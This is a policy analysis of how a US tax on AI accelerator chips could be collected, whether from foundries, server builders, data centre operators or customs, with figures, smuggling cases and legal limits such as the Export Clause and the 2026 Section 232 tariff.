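Congress could fix this by basing the tax on the number of transistors in the package. At $15 per billion transistors, the tax would be $3,000 on a package with 200 billion and $750 on one with 50 billion. Companies would then save no tax by combining two packages into one, and they could calculate the transistor count with the method in the export rule. Processing speed would be a better measure of what the buyer gets, but it depends on test conditions and on software settings that a designer can change after the final test.

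### If Taiwan taxed the chips first

Taiwan could tax accelerators much more easily than the United States could. The plants are on its territory, its inspectors can enter them, and its tax would cover accelerators bound for any country. Taiwan is also not bound by the US Constitution's ban on export taxes, which the United States had to find a way around when it wanted a share of Nvidia's sales to China. heise online's *AI Chips for China* describes a plan to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States for a security review and charge an import duty before sending them on, a detour Taiwan would not need.

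Countries usually tax goods where people use them, as the United States does when it exempts exported whiskey. A Taiwanese tax on exported chips would depart from this practice and could lead to double taxation. If Taiwan charged $1,000 on each accelerator and the United States charged $3,000, the total for American buyers would be $4,000. Congress could keep the total at $3,000 by giving a credit for the Taiwanese tax, but the Treasury would then receive only $2,000.

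The credit would also encourage Taiwan to charge more. If Taiwan raised its tax to $3,000, American buyers would pay the same total tax as before, but all of it would go to Taiwan. On one million accelerators, the Treasury would lose $3 billion. Congress could cap the credit, refuse it, or agree with Taiwan in advance on how to share the money. An agreement could help both sides, because the IRS needs someone to inspect the plants and Taiwan might do it in return for part of the revenue. South Korea could make a similar claim for the memory it produces.

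Taiwan has reasons to be careful about such a tax. It already taxes TSMC's profits, and TSMC's American customers want more of their chips made elsewhere. Taiwan also relies on the United States for its defence. A tax that pushed production to Arizona could cost Taiwan more than it raised.

### Moving orders to plants that do not pay

If a tax applied only to chips from certain plants, designers would have a strong reason to use others. Suppose TSMC's dies carried the $3,000 tax and Samsung's did not. If Samsung produced half as many working dies per wafer at the same wafer price, the dies for one accelerator would cost $1,800 instead of $900, but the designer would still save $2,100 on each accelerator. If adapting the design to Samsung's process cost $500 million, the designer would recover that after about 240,000 accelerators. The main obstacle would be whether Samsung could make enough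 dies.

Packaging is easier to move than fabrication because the designer can keep the same dies. TSMC already shares packaging work with Intel in Malaysia, and a $3,000 tax on $1,100 of packaging would give designers a much stronger reason to look for other plants.

An American tax could avoid this by charging the same amount on every accelerator for use in the United States, wherever the plant is. The importer would pay the tax if the packager had not, so moving an order from Taiwan to Malaysia would save no tax. Taiwan could not do the same with its own tax, because it cannot charge for chips that never enter Taiwan.

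China's plants are the least likely to cooperate. Heise online reports that SMIC, and probably Huawei itself, make Huawei's accelerators because TSMC is no longer allowed to. These plants will get more business because of the November rule. The Straits Times reports that Chinese designers who stay with TSMC will mostly have to use 28-nanometre and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. DIGITIMES lists the Chinese packager SJ Semiconductor among the companies adding capacity.

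A chip tax would have little influence on Chinese designers such as Huawei, which already have to use Chinese plants for their best chips. American designers are unlikely to follow them, because SMIC's processes are less advanced and export controls restrict what they can send to China. The tax could have more effect on which chips buyers in other countries choose. If the United States or Taiwan taxed every accelerator that TSMC made, a data centre in Brazil would pay up to $3,000 more for an Nvidia GPU and nothing extra for a Huawei chip. Limiting the American tax to accelerators for use in the United States would avoid giving Huawei that advantage, but foundries and packagers would then need the designer to tell them which accelerators to tax.

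## How would it work if server builders or data centre operators paid it?

Server builders and data centre operators are more likely than foundries or packagers to know where an accelerator will run. But there are many builders, and most earn little on each server. Operators are easier to find, but the company running a data centre may not own the chips inside it.

### Who builds AI servers?

Most AI servers come from Taiwanese contract manufacturers and American brands.

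| Builder | Typical customers | Where it builds |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn, also called Hon Hai | Cloud companies and server brands | Taiwan, Mexico and the United States |
| Quanta | Cloud companies | Taiwan, the United States and Thailand |
| Wistron | Dell and other brands | Taiwan and Mexico |
| Wiwynn, a Wistron affiliate | Cloud companies such as Meta and Microsoft | Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia |
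| Dell | Businesses, governments and smaller cloud companies | Partly through contract manufacturers |
| Supermicro | Smaller cloud companies, AI developers and businesses | California, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Malaysia |

Many smaller firms also put accelerators into servers, and some universities assemble their own. The large builders are growing quickly; Foxconn's sales, for example, rose by 40% in the second quarter of 2026 (Wu, 2026, *Nvidia supplier Hon Hai’s sales beat on continued AI demand*).

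A server may also have two builders. If Wistron assembles a server and Dell sells it, a tax on the first sale would fall on Wistron's price and leave out Dell's markup. A tax on the sale to the final user would include the markup, but Wistron would have to sell the server to Dell untaxed. The IRS would then need a register of firms allowed to buy untaxed servers. Criminals exploited this kind of arrangement for gasoline through daisy chains of wholesalers.

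### Two ways to buy the same server

Some cloud companies supply accelerators to the server builder instead of having the builder buy them, which makes the invoices very different even though the finished servers are identical.

Suppose a cloud company wants servers containing 10,000 accelerators. As in the earlier examples, each accelerator costs $30,000 and the rest of the server adds $4,500.

| | Builder buys the accelerators | Cloud company supplies them |
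|---|---|---|
| Builder's invoice before tax | $345 million | $45 million |
| 10% tax on the builder's invoice | $34.5 million | $4.5 million |
| 10% tax on the accelerators' value | $30 million | $30 million |
| Tax on the accelerators as a share of the invoice | 8.7% | 67% |

A tax on the builder's invoice would therefore give cloud companies a strong reason to supply their own chips. Doing so would save $30 million on this order without changing anything in the data centre. The largest companies could switch most easily, because they already deal directly with the chip designers. A small AI developer that buys complete servers from Dell would keep paying the full tax.

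Taxing the value of the accelerators would remove that incentive, but the builder may not know what the cloud company paid for them. The cloud company would have to declare the price to the builder, or the law would have to set one. Like a packager, the builder would also owe tax on chips it never owned, and would lose another $30 million if the cloud company went bankrupt before paying.

Congress could avoid this problem by taxing whichever company owned the accelerators when the builder installed them. The builder would pay the tax on accelerators it bought, and the cloud company would pay it on those it supplied. The builder would report the serial numbers of all the accelerators it installed, so the IRS could check the cloud company's return.

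### A thin margin

A 10% tax on accelerators can exceed everything a builder earns from selling the servers. Supermicro (2026) reported a gross margin of 6.3% for the last quarter of 2025. This is the share of sales left after the direct cost of the goods, and it must still cover research, administration and interest.

The table uses that report, the results for the year to June that Supermicro (2026) reported in August, and the later figures in AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings*. It assumes that accelerators make up 70% of the value of Supermicro's sales.

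| Quarter | Sales | Gross margin | Gross profit | 10% tax on accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $12.7 billion | 6.3% | $0.80 billion | $0.89 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $10.2 billion | 9.9% | $1.01 billion | $0.71 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.1 billion | 17.5% | $1.94 billion | $0.78 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $19.9 billion | 12.7% | $2.53 billion | $1.39 billion |

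The tax would have exceeded Supermicro's gross profit in the first quarter shown, but would have been only 40% of its gross profit two quarters later. Foxconn's margins have also been thin, with a gross margin of 6.35% and an operating margin of 3.43% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *Foxconn reports record third-quarter profit as AI demand soars*. Those figures cover the whole company, including its consumer electronics business. At a 3.43% operating margin, a builder would earn about $1,180 on a $34,500 server, so evading a $3,000 tax would be worth more than twice its profit on the sale.

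Builders would add most of the tax to their prices, so it would not wipe out their profits every quarter. The more immediate problem is that the tax could be due before customers pay. Suppose a builder delivers the 10,000 accelerators in September, the tax is due at the end of October, and the customer pays at the end of December. The builder has to cover the $30 million tax for two months. At 8% interest, this costs $400,000, or $40 per accelerator. That is about 2% of the builder's gross profit on the order at Supermicro's lowest margin.

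The interest is affordable, and a builder that buys the accelerators already has to finance $300 million for the chips. Contracts signed before the tax begins are a greater risk. About $2.3 billion of Supermicro's sales between July and September 2026 came from systems that it had planned to deliver earlier, according to AlphaSense. If a new tax had begun during such a delay, Supermicro would have owed about $160 million that its original prices did not include. Congress could let builders add the tax to the price of existing contracts.

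### Chips that are never sold in a server

A tax on sales of servers would miss accelerators that reach the data centre by another route:

- **Spare boards.** Accelerators fail, and operators keep replacements in stock. If a data centre with 10,000 accelerators replaced 5% of them each year, it would install 500 new ones without buying a server. At $3,000 each, the lost tax would be $1.5 million a year.
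- **Upgrades.** An operator can remove old accelerators from a server and put newer ones in the same slots, if the power supply and cooling can support them.
- **Loose cards.** Resellers sell some accelerators as cards that a customer can plug into an ordinary server.

Chips sold outside servers could make up a large share of the market. CSIS estimates that servers accounted for roughly 72% of the value of US GPU imports in 2025. American builders probably installed many of the remaining GPUs in their own servers, but some may have gone straight to users.

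The tax itself would increase this share. A builder could sell a server with empty slots for $4,500 per accelerator and let an affiliate sell the accelerators separately. The statute would have to tax anyone who installs an untaxed accelerator, which could include a university laboratory. It would also need a credit for warranty replacements, because the operator would otherwise pay the tax twice for the use of one accelerator.

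### What smuggling cases show

Accelerator smugglers have mostly exploited the part of the supply chain that starts with the server builder or reseller. In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would use servers from Dell and Supermicro. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister said the authorities did not know whether the servers had stayed there.

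Other chips disappeared from the records inside the United States. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers at American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with another brand's.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that the group had used dummy servers to fool inspectors. They did not charge Supermicro itself.

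In cases like these, the designer had a record of its first sale, but later documents gave a false user or destination. This is evidence against relying on a reseller's statement about where a chip will go. Given the allegations about labels and dummy servers, an inspector should read the serial number from the chip's own electronics, not just from a sticker.

The smuggling cases do not show how common tax evasion would be, because prosecutors bring charges only in the schemes they discover, and buyers of smuggled chips have a different motive from tax evaders. A Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy an H200 may pay far more than the normal price for a smuggled one. An American company can buy the chip openly, so evading the tax would save it at most $3,000 on a $30,000 purchase, and it would risk fines and the loss of the designer's warranty.

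The two kinds of evasion also require opposite lies. An export smuggler claims that the chips will stay in an approved country, while someone evading a tax on American use would claim that they had gone abroad. Smuggling chips out of the United States would therefore not reduce revenue from such a tax. If the designer had already paid, the Treasury would keep the money, because the smuggler would be unlikely to reveal the export by requesting a refund.

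### Senator Wyden's tax on data centre operators

Congress could collect further downstream by taxing the companies that run the accelerators. The most detailed federal plan is the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper that Senator Ron Wyden released in August 2026. It would tax the gross receipts (revenue before deducting costs) of data centres in the United States at a low single-digit percentage rate.

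The company responsible for running the data centre and able to sell its services would owe the tax. This is often the owner, but if a tenant runs the data centre, the tenant would owe the tax instead of the landlord. The white paper's proposal would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments, and small local operators that do not sell their services to the largest cloud companies.

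Many data centres have no receipts to tax. If Google trains its own model on its own TPUs, no customer pays for the computing. The white paper would deal with this by calculating a "deemed minimum" from the data centre's costs:

1. The government adds part of the cost of the buildings and equipment to the year's spending on items such as rent, wages and electricity.
2. It adds a profit markup based on returns in the technology industry.
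3. The operator pays tax on either this total or its actual receipts, whichever is greater.

The white paper does not specify the markup or the share of asset costs to count. Suppose the law counts a fifth of asset costs each year and sets the markup at 15% and the tax rate at 3%. A company has a data centre with $10 billion of assets and spends $600 million a year on running it. It sells $1 billion of services to other companies and uses the remaining capacity itself.

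| | Amount |
|---|---|
| One fifth of asset costs | $2.0 billion |
| Annual running costs | $0.6 billion |
| Deemed minimum, with a 15% markup | $2.99 billion |
| Actual receipts | $1.0 billion |
| Tax on actual receipts | $30 million |
| Tax the company owes | $90 million |

Under these assumptions, the deemed minimum would work partly like a tax on chips. A $30,000 accelerator would add $6,900 to the minimum and $207 to the tax each year. Over five years, the operator would pay $1,035 in tax on it, about a third of the $3,000 excise in the earlier examples. If the operator's actual receipts were above the minimum, buying another accelerator would raise its tax only by increasing those receipts.

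### The $25 billion and $2 billion thresholds

The deemed minimum would apply only to large companies and the data centres that serve them. In the white paper's example, a "massive data center operator" would be any business whose data centre assets originally cost more than $25 billion. The rule would cover every data centre that such a business owned, leased or operated.

A company that spent at least $2 billion a year on data centre services could count as a "major data center payor". Any data centre that devoted more than half its services to that customer would be subject to the minimum. Suppose an AI developer spends $3 billion a year on computing and uses 60% of a data centre owned by a small cloud company. The minimum would apply to the cloud company even though its own assets were far below $25 billion. If the developer instead used 49% of each of several data centres, it could keep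 them all exempt, unless the final law counted them together.

The same rules would apply when a large company used loans, guarantees or other deals to control a data centre without owning it. This could affect chip designers as well as cloud companies, since Nvidia has guaranteed obligations connected to a data centre site in Ohio. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson warn in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the reference to complex financial arrangements could extend the rules to many other companies.

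Older equipment would reduce a data centre's tax, except at the largest companies. If a data centre had $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20%. The calculation uses original cost, so a server from 2022 would count at its full purchase price even after it had lost nearly all its value. Operators would therefore have a reason to keep obsolete machines on their books.

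According to the Senate Finance Committee, the discussion draft that followed in October would also end research credits for data centres, which the white paper had not listed.

### Critics and supporters

The main objection is that a small tax on revenue can take a large share of profit. *Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (Michel 2026) gives the example of a $1 billion data centre with $220 million of revenue and a 15% profit margin, or $33 million of profit. A 3% tax on its revenue would be $6.6 million, a fifth of that profit. In Santa Clara County, California, existing taxes take 80% of profit, so the new tax would bring the total to 100%. If the profit margin were 10%, total rates would exceed 100% in four of the 12 places the paper compares.

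Michel's arithmetic is correct, but Michel assumes that the operator can neither raise prices nor deduct the new tax from its taxable income. Deducting it at the 21% federal rate would reduce its net cost to $5.2 million and the total tax burden in Santa Clara County to about 96%. Most of that burden would still come from existing taxes, particularly property taxes.

A receipts tax takes the largest share of profit from the least profitable operators, but Wyden wants the largest and richest companies to pay most of the tax. A chip excise has the same problem, and operators would have to pay it sooner. If accelerators accounted for half the cost of Michel's data centre, the operator would pay $50 million in a 10% excise when it bought them, as much as it would pay in seven and a half years of the receipts tax.

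Lautz and colleagues add that the white paper leaves "internet infrastructure" and "small local data center operators" undefined, and that companies may build abroad instead. They also argue that existing taxes on corporate income, capital gains and property will probably capture any unusually high returns from AI. Ramzanali gives reasons to doubt this, citing effective federal tax rates of 1.4% for Amazon, 2.4% for Microsoft, 3.6% for Meta and 7.9% for Alphabet, compared with the statutory 21%.

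Those low rates may be partly temporary, because companies can deduct new equipment immediately, which leaves them smaller deductions later. Lautz and colleagues estimate that ending the immediate deduction, as Senator Warner's bill proposes, would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036. How much tax the companies eventually pay will depend on how long they keep increasing their investment.

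In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel would rather tax capital income more heavily across the whole economy. They argue that any tax on AI must either slow its use, which shrinks the tax base, or raise money without slowing it much. The real estate industry objects more to losing tax breaks. Roundtable Weekly's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026) calls the proposed changes discriminatory because they would exclude data centres from rules that apply to other investments.

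Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supports the tax and wants tighter rules. It suggests that small data centres register with the IRS so that large companies cannot misuse their exemption. It also worries that companies will expand old facilities to escape the tax. The white paper already limits this by basing the relief on the age of the assets, so new servers in an old building would reduce the exempt share.

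Public Citizen would also add an excise on data centres' energy use, with a lower rate for operators that help cut household electricity prices by at least 1%. Virginia has already enacted a tax on data centres' electricity. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) explains that the state kept its tax incentives for buying equipment, including replacements, and added a surtax on operations. A chip excise would do almost the reverse, taxing the purchase but not the operation.

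### Taxing chips that are already installed

An operator knows which accelerators it is running in the United States, so a tax on operators would not depend on a designer's forecast of where each chip will go. The IRS could also inspect the data centre and seize equipment if the operator did not pay. No tax would be due on chips sent to Tokyo, so nobody would need a refund for them.

A tax on operators could also cover accelerators that designers sold before the law took effect. Instead of charging $3,000 once, Congress could charge the owner $600 a year for each accelerator in use, for up to five years. Suppose a company already has 100,000 accelerators and installs another 50,000 in the first year of the tax. A one-time excise on new chips would raise $150 million. The annual charge would raise $90 million that year and would keep raising money if the company stopped buying.

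Owners of heavy trucks already pay a federal tax of up to $550 a year, and states ask for proof of payment before they register a truck. Accelerators have no equivalent registration, so the IRS would need a list of data centres and the serial numbers of the chips in each one. Five companies would account for most of the chips, but officials would still have to find accelerators in offices, laboratories and rented cages inside other firms' buildings.

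The annual charge would add to the incentive to move computing abroad, because an operator could avoid the remaining payments by exporting accelerators it had already installed. Wyden's white paper leaves open how to treat foreign data centres that serve the United States, but it would tax services that data centres in space provide to American customers.

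## How would it work if customs collected it at import?

Most accelerators for American data centres pass through a US port, where an importer already files a declaration and pays any duty. Congress could use this procedure for either a tariff, which would apply only to imported chips, or an excise, which would also cover American-made ones. Customs would collect the excise on imports and the IRS would collect it on domestic production, much as customs and the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau divide the tax on whiskey.

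Customs officers can hold goods until the importer deals with the tax, a power they don't have over a packager's test records in Taiwan. But they would have to work out which boxes contained accelerators and how many each one held.

### What an importer declares

The importer of record is usually the owner or buyer of the goods, or a licensed broker acting for one of them. A foreign company can be the importer if it has an agent in the United States. An import normally involves five steps:

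1. The importer files an entry so that CBP, the customs agency, can release the goods.
2. It classifies the goods under a ten-digit code in the US tariff schedule, which determines the rate of duty.
3. It declares their value, which is normally the price in the sale that sent them to the United States.
4. It files a fuller summary and pays within ten working days of release, although regular importers can pay once a month.
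5. CBP settles the final amount, usually within a year. The importer must keep its records for five years, and CBP can audit them.

The importer must also have a bond, in which an insurer promises to pay if the importer does not. The usual bond covers 10% of the duties, taxes and fees that the importer paid in the previous year, with a minimum of $50,000. A company that imported 100,000 accelerators a year would owe $300 million at $3,000 each, so it would need a $30 million bond. In the first year of the tax, however, the formula could require only $50,000, because importers have paid so little duty on servers. CBP would have to demand larger bonds from the start. GAO reported in 2016 that importers had failed to pay about $2.3 billion in antidumping and countervailing duties. CBP often calculates those duties long after the goods arrive, and by then a shell company that imported them may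 have disappeared.

Customs law already counts accelerators that a cloud company gives a server builder free of charge. The builder's invoice leaves them out, which would be a problem for a tax on server builders, but the importer has to add their value to the declaration. Customs lawyers call such a contribution an "assist". If the builder charges $36,000 for a server and the cloud company supplied eight accelerators worth $240,000, the declared value is $276,000.

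The declared value can still be low. Design work done in the United States does not count as an assist. If Google bought TPUs for $9,000 each, as in an earlier example, each would add only $9,000 to a server's declared value, while a similar Nvidia GPU would add $30,000. Importers can also choose which price to declare when goods are sold more than once before import. In *Nissho Iwai American Corp. v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court let an importer use the price from the first sale, provided that the goods were clearly destined for the United States. If a contract manufacturer in Mexico sold a server to a brand for $250,000, and the brand resold it for $276,000 before it crossed the border, the importer could declare $250,000.

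A fixed sum per accelerator would avoid these disputes over value, but customs forms do not ask how many accelerators a server contains.

### Bare chips, boards and servers

AI hardware enters the country under several tariff codes. The examples in the table come from *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a note by economists at the Federal Reserve.

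| Form | Tariff code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare chip | 8542.31 | A GPU that nobody has yet mounted on a board |
| Board with several accelerators | 8471.80 | Nvidia's HGX baseboard |
| Card or other part | 8473.30 | A GeForce graphics card |
| Server | 8471.50 | Nvidia's DGX server |

Few GPUs seem to arrive as bare chips. De Soyres and colleagues found that imports under the detailed code for GPUs were far lower than expected from TSMC's output for Nvidia, probably because other factories had already built the GPUs into cards and servers. By the CSIS estimate cited earlier, servers make up roughly 72% of the value of GPU imports, so boards, cards and bare chips together make up about 28%. CSIS also estimates that about 80% of all US semiconductor imports arrive inside other goods. Official trade statistics can't give an exact count of accelerators because all four codes also cover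 ordinary computer equipment.

The codes are unreliable. In July 2025, the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade between them in boards, parts and servers combined. The United States recorded most of it under the server code, while Taiwan recorded more under each of the other two codes. A tax that applied to servers but not boards would give importers a reason to use Taiwan's classification.

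Taiwan and Mexico supply most of the servers. CSIS puts their 2025 server exports to the United States at $86 billion and $80 billion respectively. In the first half of 2026, Taiwan had 36% of the market and Mexico 34.5%, according to a bank's analysis reported in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Some of Mexico's exports probably began in Taiwan, since S&P Global (2026) reports that Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146% in the year to June 2026, led by computer servers.

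Customs would get a poor estimate of the number of accelerators by counting the machines imported. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of processing units the United States imported from Mexico fell by 9%, while their average value rose three and a half times, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, opposes tariffs on servers, but the figures come from the Census Bureau. One likely explanation is that builders now put more accelerators, and more expensive ones, into each machine.

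Taxing only bare chips would miss most of the trade. The U.S. Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* reports that imports of computers rose by $6.9 billion that month and computer accessories by $6.6 billion, while semiconductors rose by only $1.2 billion. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* warns that such a tax would also encourage companies to move the last stages of assembly abroad. It calls the alternative, a tariff on everything that contains a semiconductor, a "logistical nightmare". A tax on accelerators would cover far fewer products, because toasters and cars do not contain them.

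### From a share of sales to a tariff

The United States has already moved the collection of one charge on AI chips from the designer to the border. In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip and AMD sell its MI308 to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The designers would have paid after each sale. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into law.

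Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since told members of Congress that he told the administration Nvidia would not pay, because he saw no legal basis for the charge. This account comes from a weak source, News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026), which repeats reporting by MS NOW.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, and AMD the MI325X, for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. Two government actions in January 2026 put this into effect. First, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a general policy of refusing export licences for these chips with case-by-case review. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the new policy covers only chips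 exported from the United States after an independent American laboratory has tested them. The bureau still presumes it will refuse licences to ship them to China from anywhere else.

The second action was a 25% tariff, which began on 15 January. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so an importer has to bring it to the United States for testing before it can go to China. The importer pays the tariff when the chip arrives in the United States. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* concludes that the tariff is unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country.

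| Start or announcement | Charge | Who would pay | Amount on a $30,000 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 15% of revenue from certain sales to China | Designer, after the sale | $4,500 |
| December 2025 | 25% of sales to China | Not specified | $7,500 |
| January 2026 | 25% tariff | Importer, on arrival | $7,500 if the declared value is $30,000 |

The declared value could be much lower than the price in China. A chip that comes to the United States only for testing may have no American buyer, so there may be no suitable sale on which to base the value. CBP would then base it on something else, such as the value of similar imports or production cost plus a normal profit. If that value were close to the example accelerator's $6,000 build cost, the tariff would be about $1,500.

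### The ban on export taxes

The administration probably chose a tariff because of the Constitution's Export Clause: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court applies the clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it barred a tax on insurance for goods in transit abroad, even though Congress had not aimed the tax at exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a port charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo. The government called the charge a user fee, but the Court held that a user fee must fairly match the services exporters receive.

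A 15% share of chip revenue would be very hard to defend as a fee for services. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids the Commerce Department from charging for export licence applications. The government's best argument for the August 2025 deal may have been that a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China is not "exported from any State".

The January rule weakens that argument by requiring the chips to pass through the United States. The government can now say that it taxes them as imports, which the Constitution allows. Critics can answer that the tariff exempts nearly every American use, so in practice it falls on chips bound for China. The Court has upheld some taxes on goods made for export, including one in *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904) on cheese that a manufacturer had contracted to sell abroad. But that tax applied to all cheese of that kind, wherever the buyer was.

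Congress could therefore tax every accelerator at manufacture or import without violating the clause, even if some were later exported. Taxing only the exported ones would be much riskier.

Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, challenged the China charges in December 2026. *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that, according to Meeks, Nvidia's top lawyer, Teter, told congressional investigators that Trump personally negotiated the government's share with Nvidia's chief executive. Meeks also called the H200 arrangement a workaround, according to *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (EconoTimes, 2026). "They were trying to do something illegal," he said, as quoted in *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional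 restrictions on GPU export fees* (Shilov, 2026).

Teter's reported opinion is stronger evidence about the revenue share than about the tariff, which has a different legal basis. Meeks's accusation does not stop either charge. A court could, but the companies with the clearest right to sue are those that pay the charges, and they need the government's permission to sell in China.

### Which chips does the January tariff cover?

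Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the proclamation that created it, applies to goods with two measurable features. One is memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the chip and its memory. The other is total processing performance:

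**Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation**

Nvidia's data sheet gives the H200 about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its score is about 15,800. The annex to the proclamation taxes chips in two narrow ranges: scores of 14,000–17,500 with bandwidth of 4,500–5,000 gigabytes per second, and scores of 20,800–21,100 with bandwidth of 5,800–6,200 gigabytes per second. The table applies these ranges to the manufacturers' published figures.

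| Chip | Performance score | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes, first range |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, second range |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The B200 is far more powerful than the H200 but falls outside the tariff. Excluding it makes sense for a charge on specific chips bound for China, but a general tax would need a performance minimum with no upper limit. The definition also omits the tariff code for bare chips, so it covers an H200 on a board but apparently not the chip alone.

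A server that contains a covered chip pays 25% on its entire declared value, including the power supplies and fans. The White House exempts seven uses in the United States:

- data centres
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- startups
- consumer electronics, such as gaming computers
- civil industry outside data centres, such as factory robots
- the public sector

The Commerce Secretary can add other exemptions. A facility counts as a "data centre" only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI, so a 60-megawatt facility does not qualify, though its owner might still claim another exemption. A "startup" is what securities law calls an emerging growth company, which can have annual revenue of more than $1 billion.

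The importer claims an exemption by entering the matching tariff code on its declaration. The proclamation does not require the data centre or an independent inspector to certify the use, and it leaves the Commerce Secretary to decide whether certificates are necessary. White & Case notes that the original instructions did not explain how to prove an exempt use, although CBP requires documents for similar exemptions, such as the one for farm machinery. An importer could intend to send a server to a large data centre but later sell it to a small one, so a broader tax with these exemptions would need checks after the goods left the port.

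The proclamation denies drawback, so companies cannot recover the tariff when they send the chips on to China. They may still be able to avoid it by using foreign trade zones, which are sites in the United States where companies can store or process goods before they formally enter the American market. The tariff applies when goods enter for consumption, and goods that leave a zone for another country normally do not enter for consumption. If a laboratory tested H200s inside a zone, the importer could argue that it owed nothing. The proclamation fixes the chips' tariff status when they arrive in the zone, but this does not clearly create a duty on chips that leave for China. The government could close this gap by refusing export licences to companies that used it.

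### Plans to tax servers

Under the January exemptions, importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the United States in the first half of 2026 while paying little or no tariff, according to Hsiao (2026), *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. A 25% tariff on all of them would have raised $35.8 billion if imports had stayed the same.

Other AI goods have also faced low tariffs. Waugh (2026) finds in *Trade in AI-Related Products* that a broad group of AI-related goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Their effective tariff rate was 4.5%, compared with 12.1% for other goods, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*.

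The proclamation described the tariff as the first of two phases, with broader tariffs possible after trade negotiations. It also required the Commerce Secretary to report on the market for data centre chips by 1 July, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. The government had not published that report by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

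Reports of a much wider tariff appeared that same week. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* reported that the administration might drop the data centre exemption. 정 (2026), in *美, 반도체·서버·노트북에 추가 관세 검토*, added that officials were discussing phasing in the tariff and exempting foreign companies that invest in American chip production, but had not settled the rates. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has described a similar plan, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

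Exempting companies that invest in American manufacturing would reduce the tariff's revenue. TSMC, Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have all committed to manufacturing there, and CSIS estimates that such an exemption would leave data centres with little extra cost.

CCIA reported on 23 October that the data centre exemption was still under review, and it wants the exemption to cover smaller data centres too. It estimates that a 25% tariff on semiconductors and servers would add 15.6% to the cost of building data centres and put about $900 billion of investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. That estimate depends on how much investment companies would cancel, and CCIA's members include companies that would pay the tariff.

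On 25 November, the US Trade Representative made the next formal proposal, for tariffs on Taiwan under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026) reports a main option of 15% and an alternative of up to 25%. The draft excludes complete servers, processing units and integrated circuits, but would tax power supplies, batteries and fans imported separately, unless they are for civil aircraft. A company that imported parts to build servers in Texas could therefore pay more than one that imported finished servers from Taiwan. The public can comment until 5 January 2027, and hearings begin on 25 January. As of early December, the January exemption for data centres still appears to be in force.

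### Taxing one part of an imported product

Customs has some experience taxing only part of an imported product. Before the administration changed the metal tariffs in April 2026, the duty on some goods applied only to their steel or aluminium content, according to a notice from CBP's Machinery Center. KPMG's *U.S. CBP guidance regarding Section 232 import duties* (2026) describes similar treatment for certain trucks assembled in North America, whose importers pay duty on only part of the trucks' value. With a 10% tax on the accelerators' value, the importer of a server with $240,000 of accelerators would owe $24,000. But the importer could save $2,000 by moving $20,000 of the price from the accelerators to the rest of the server.

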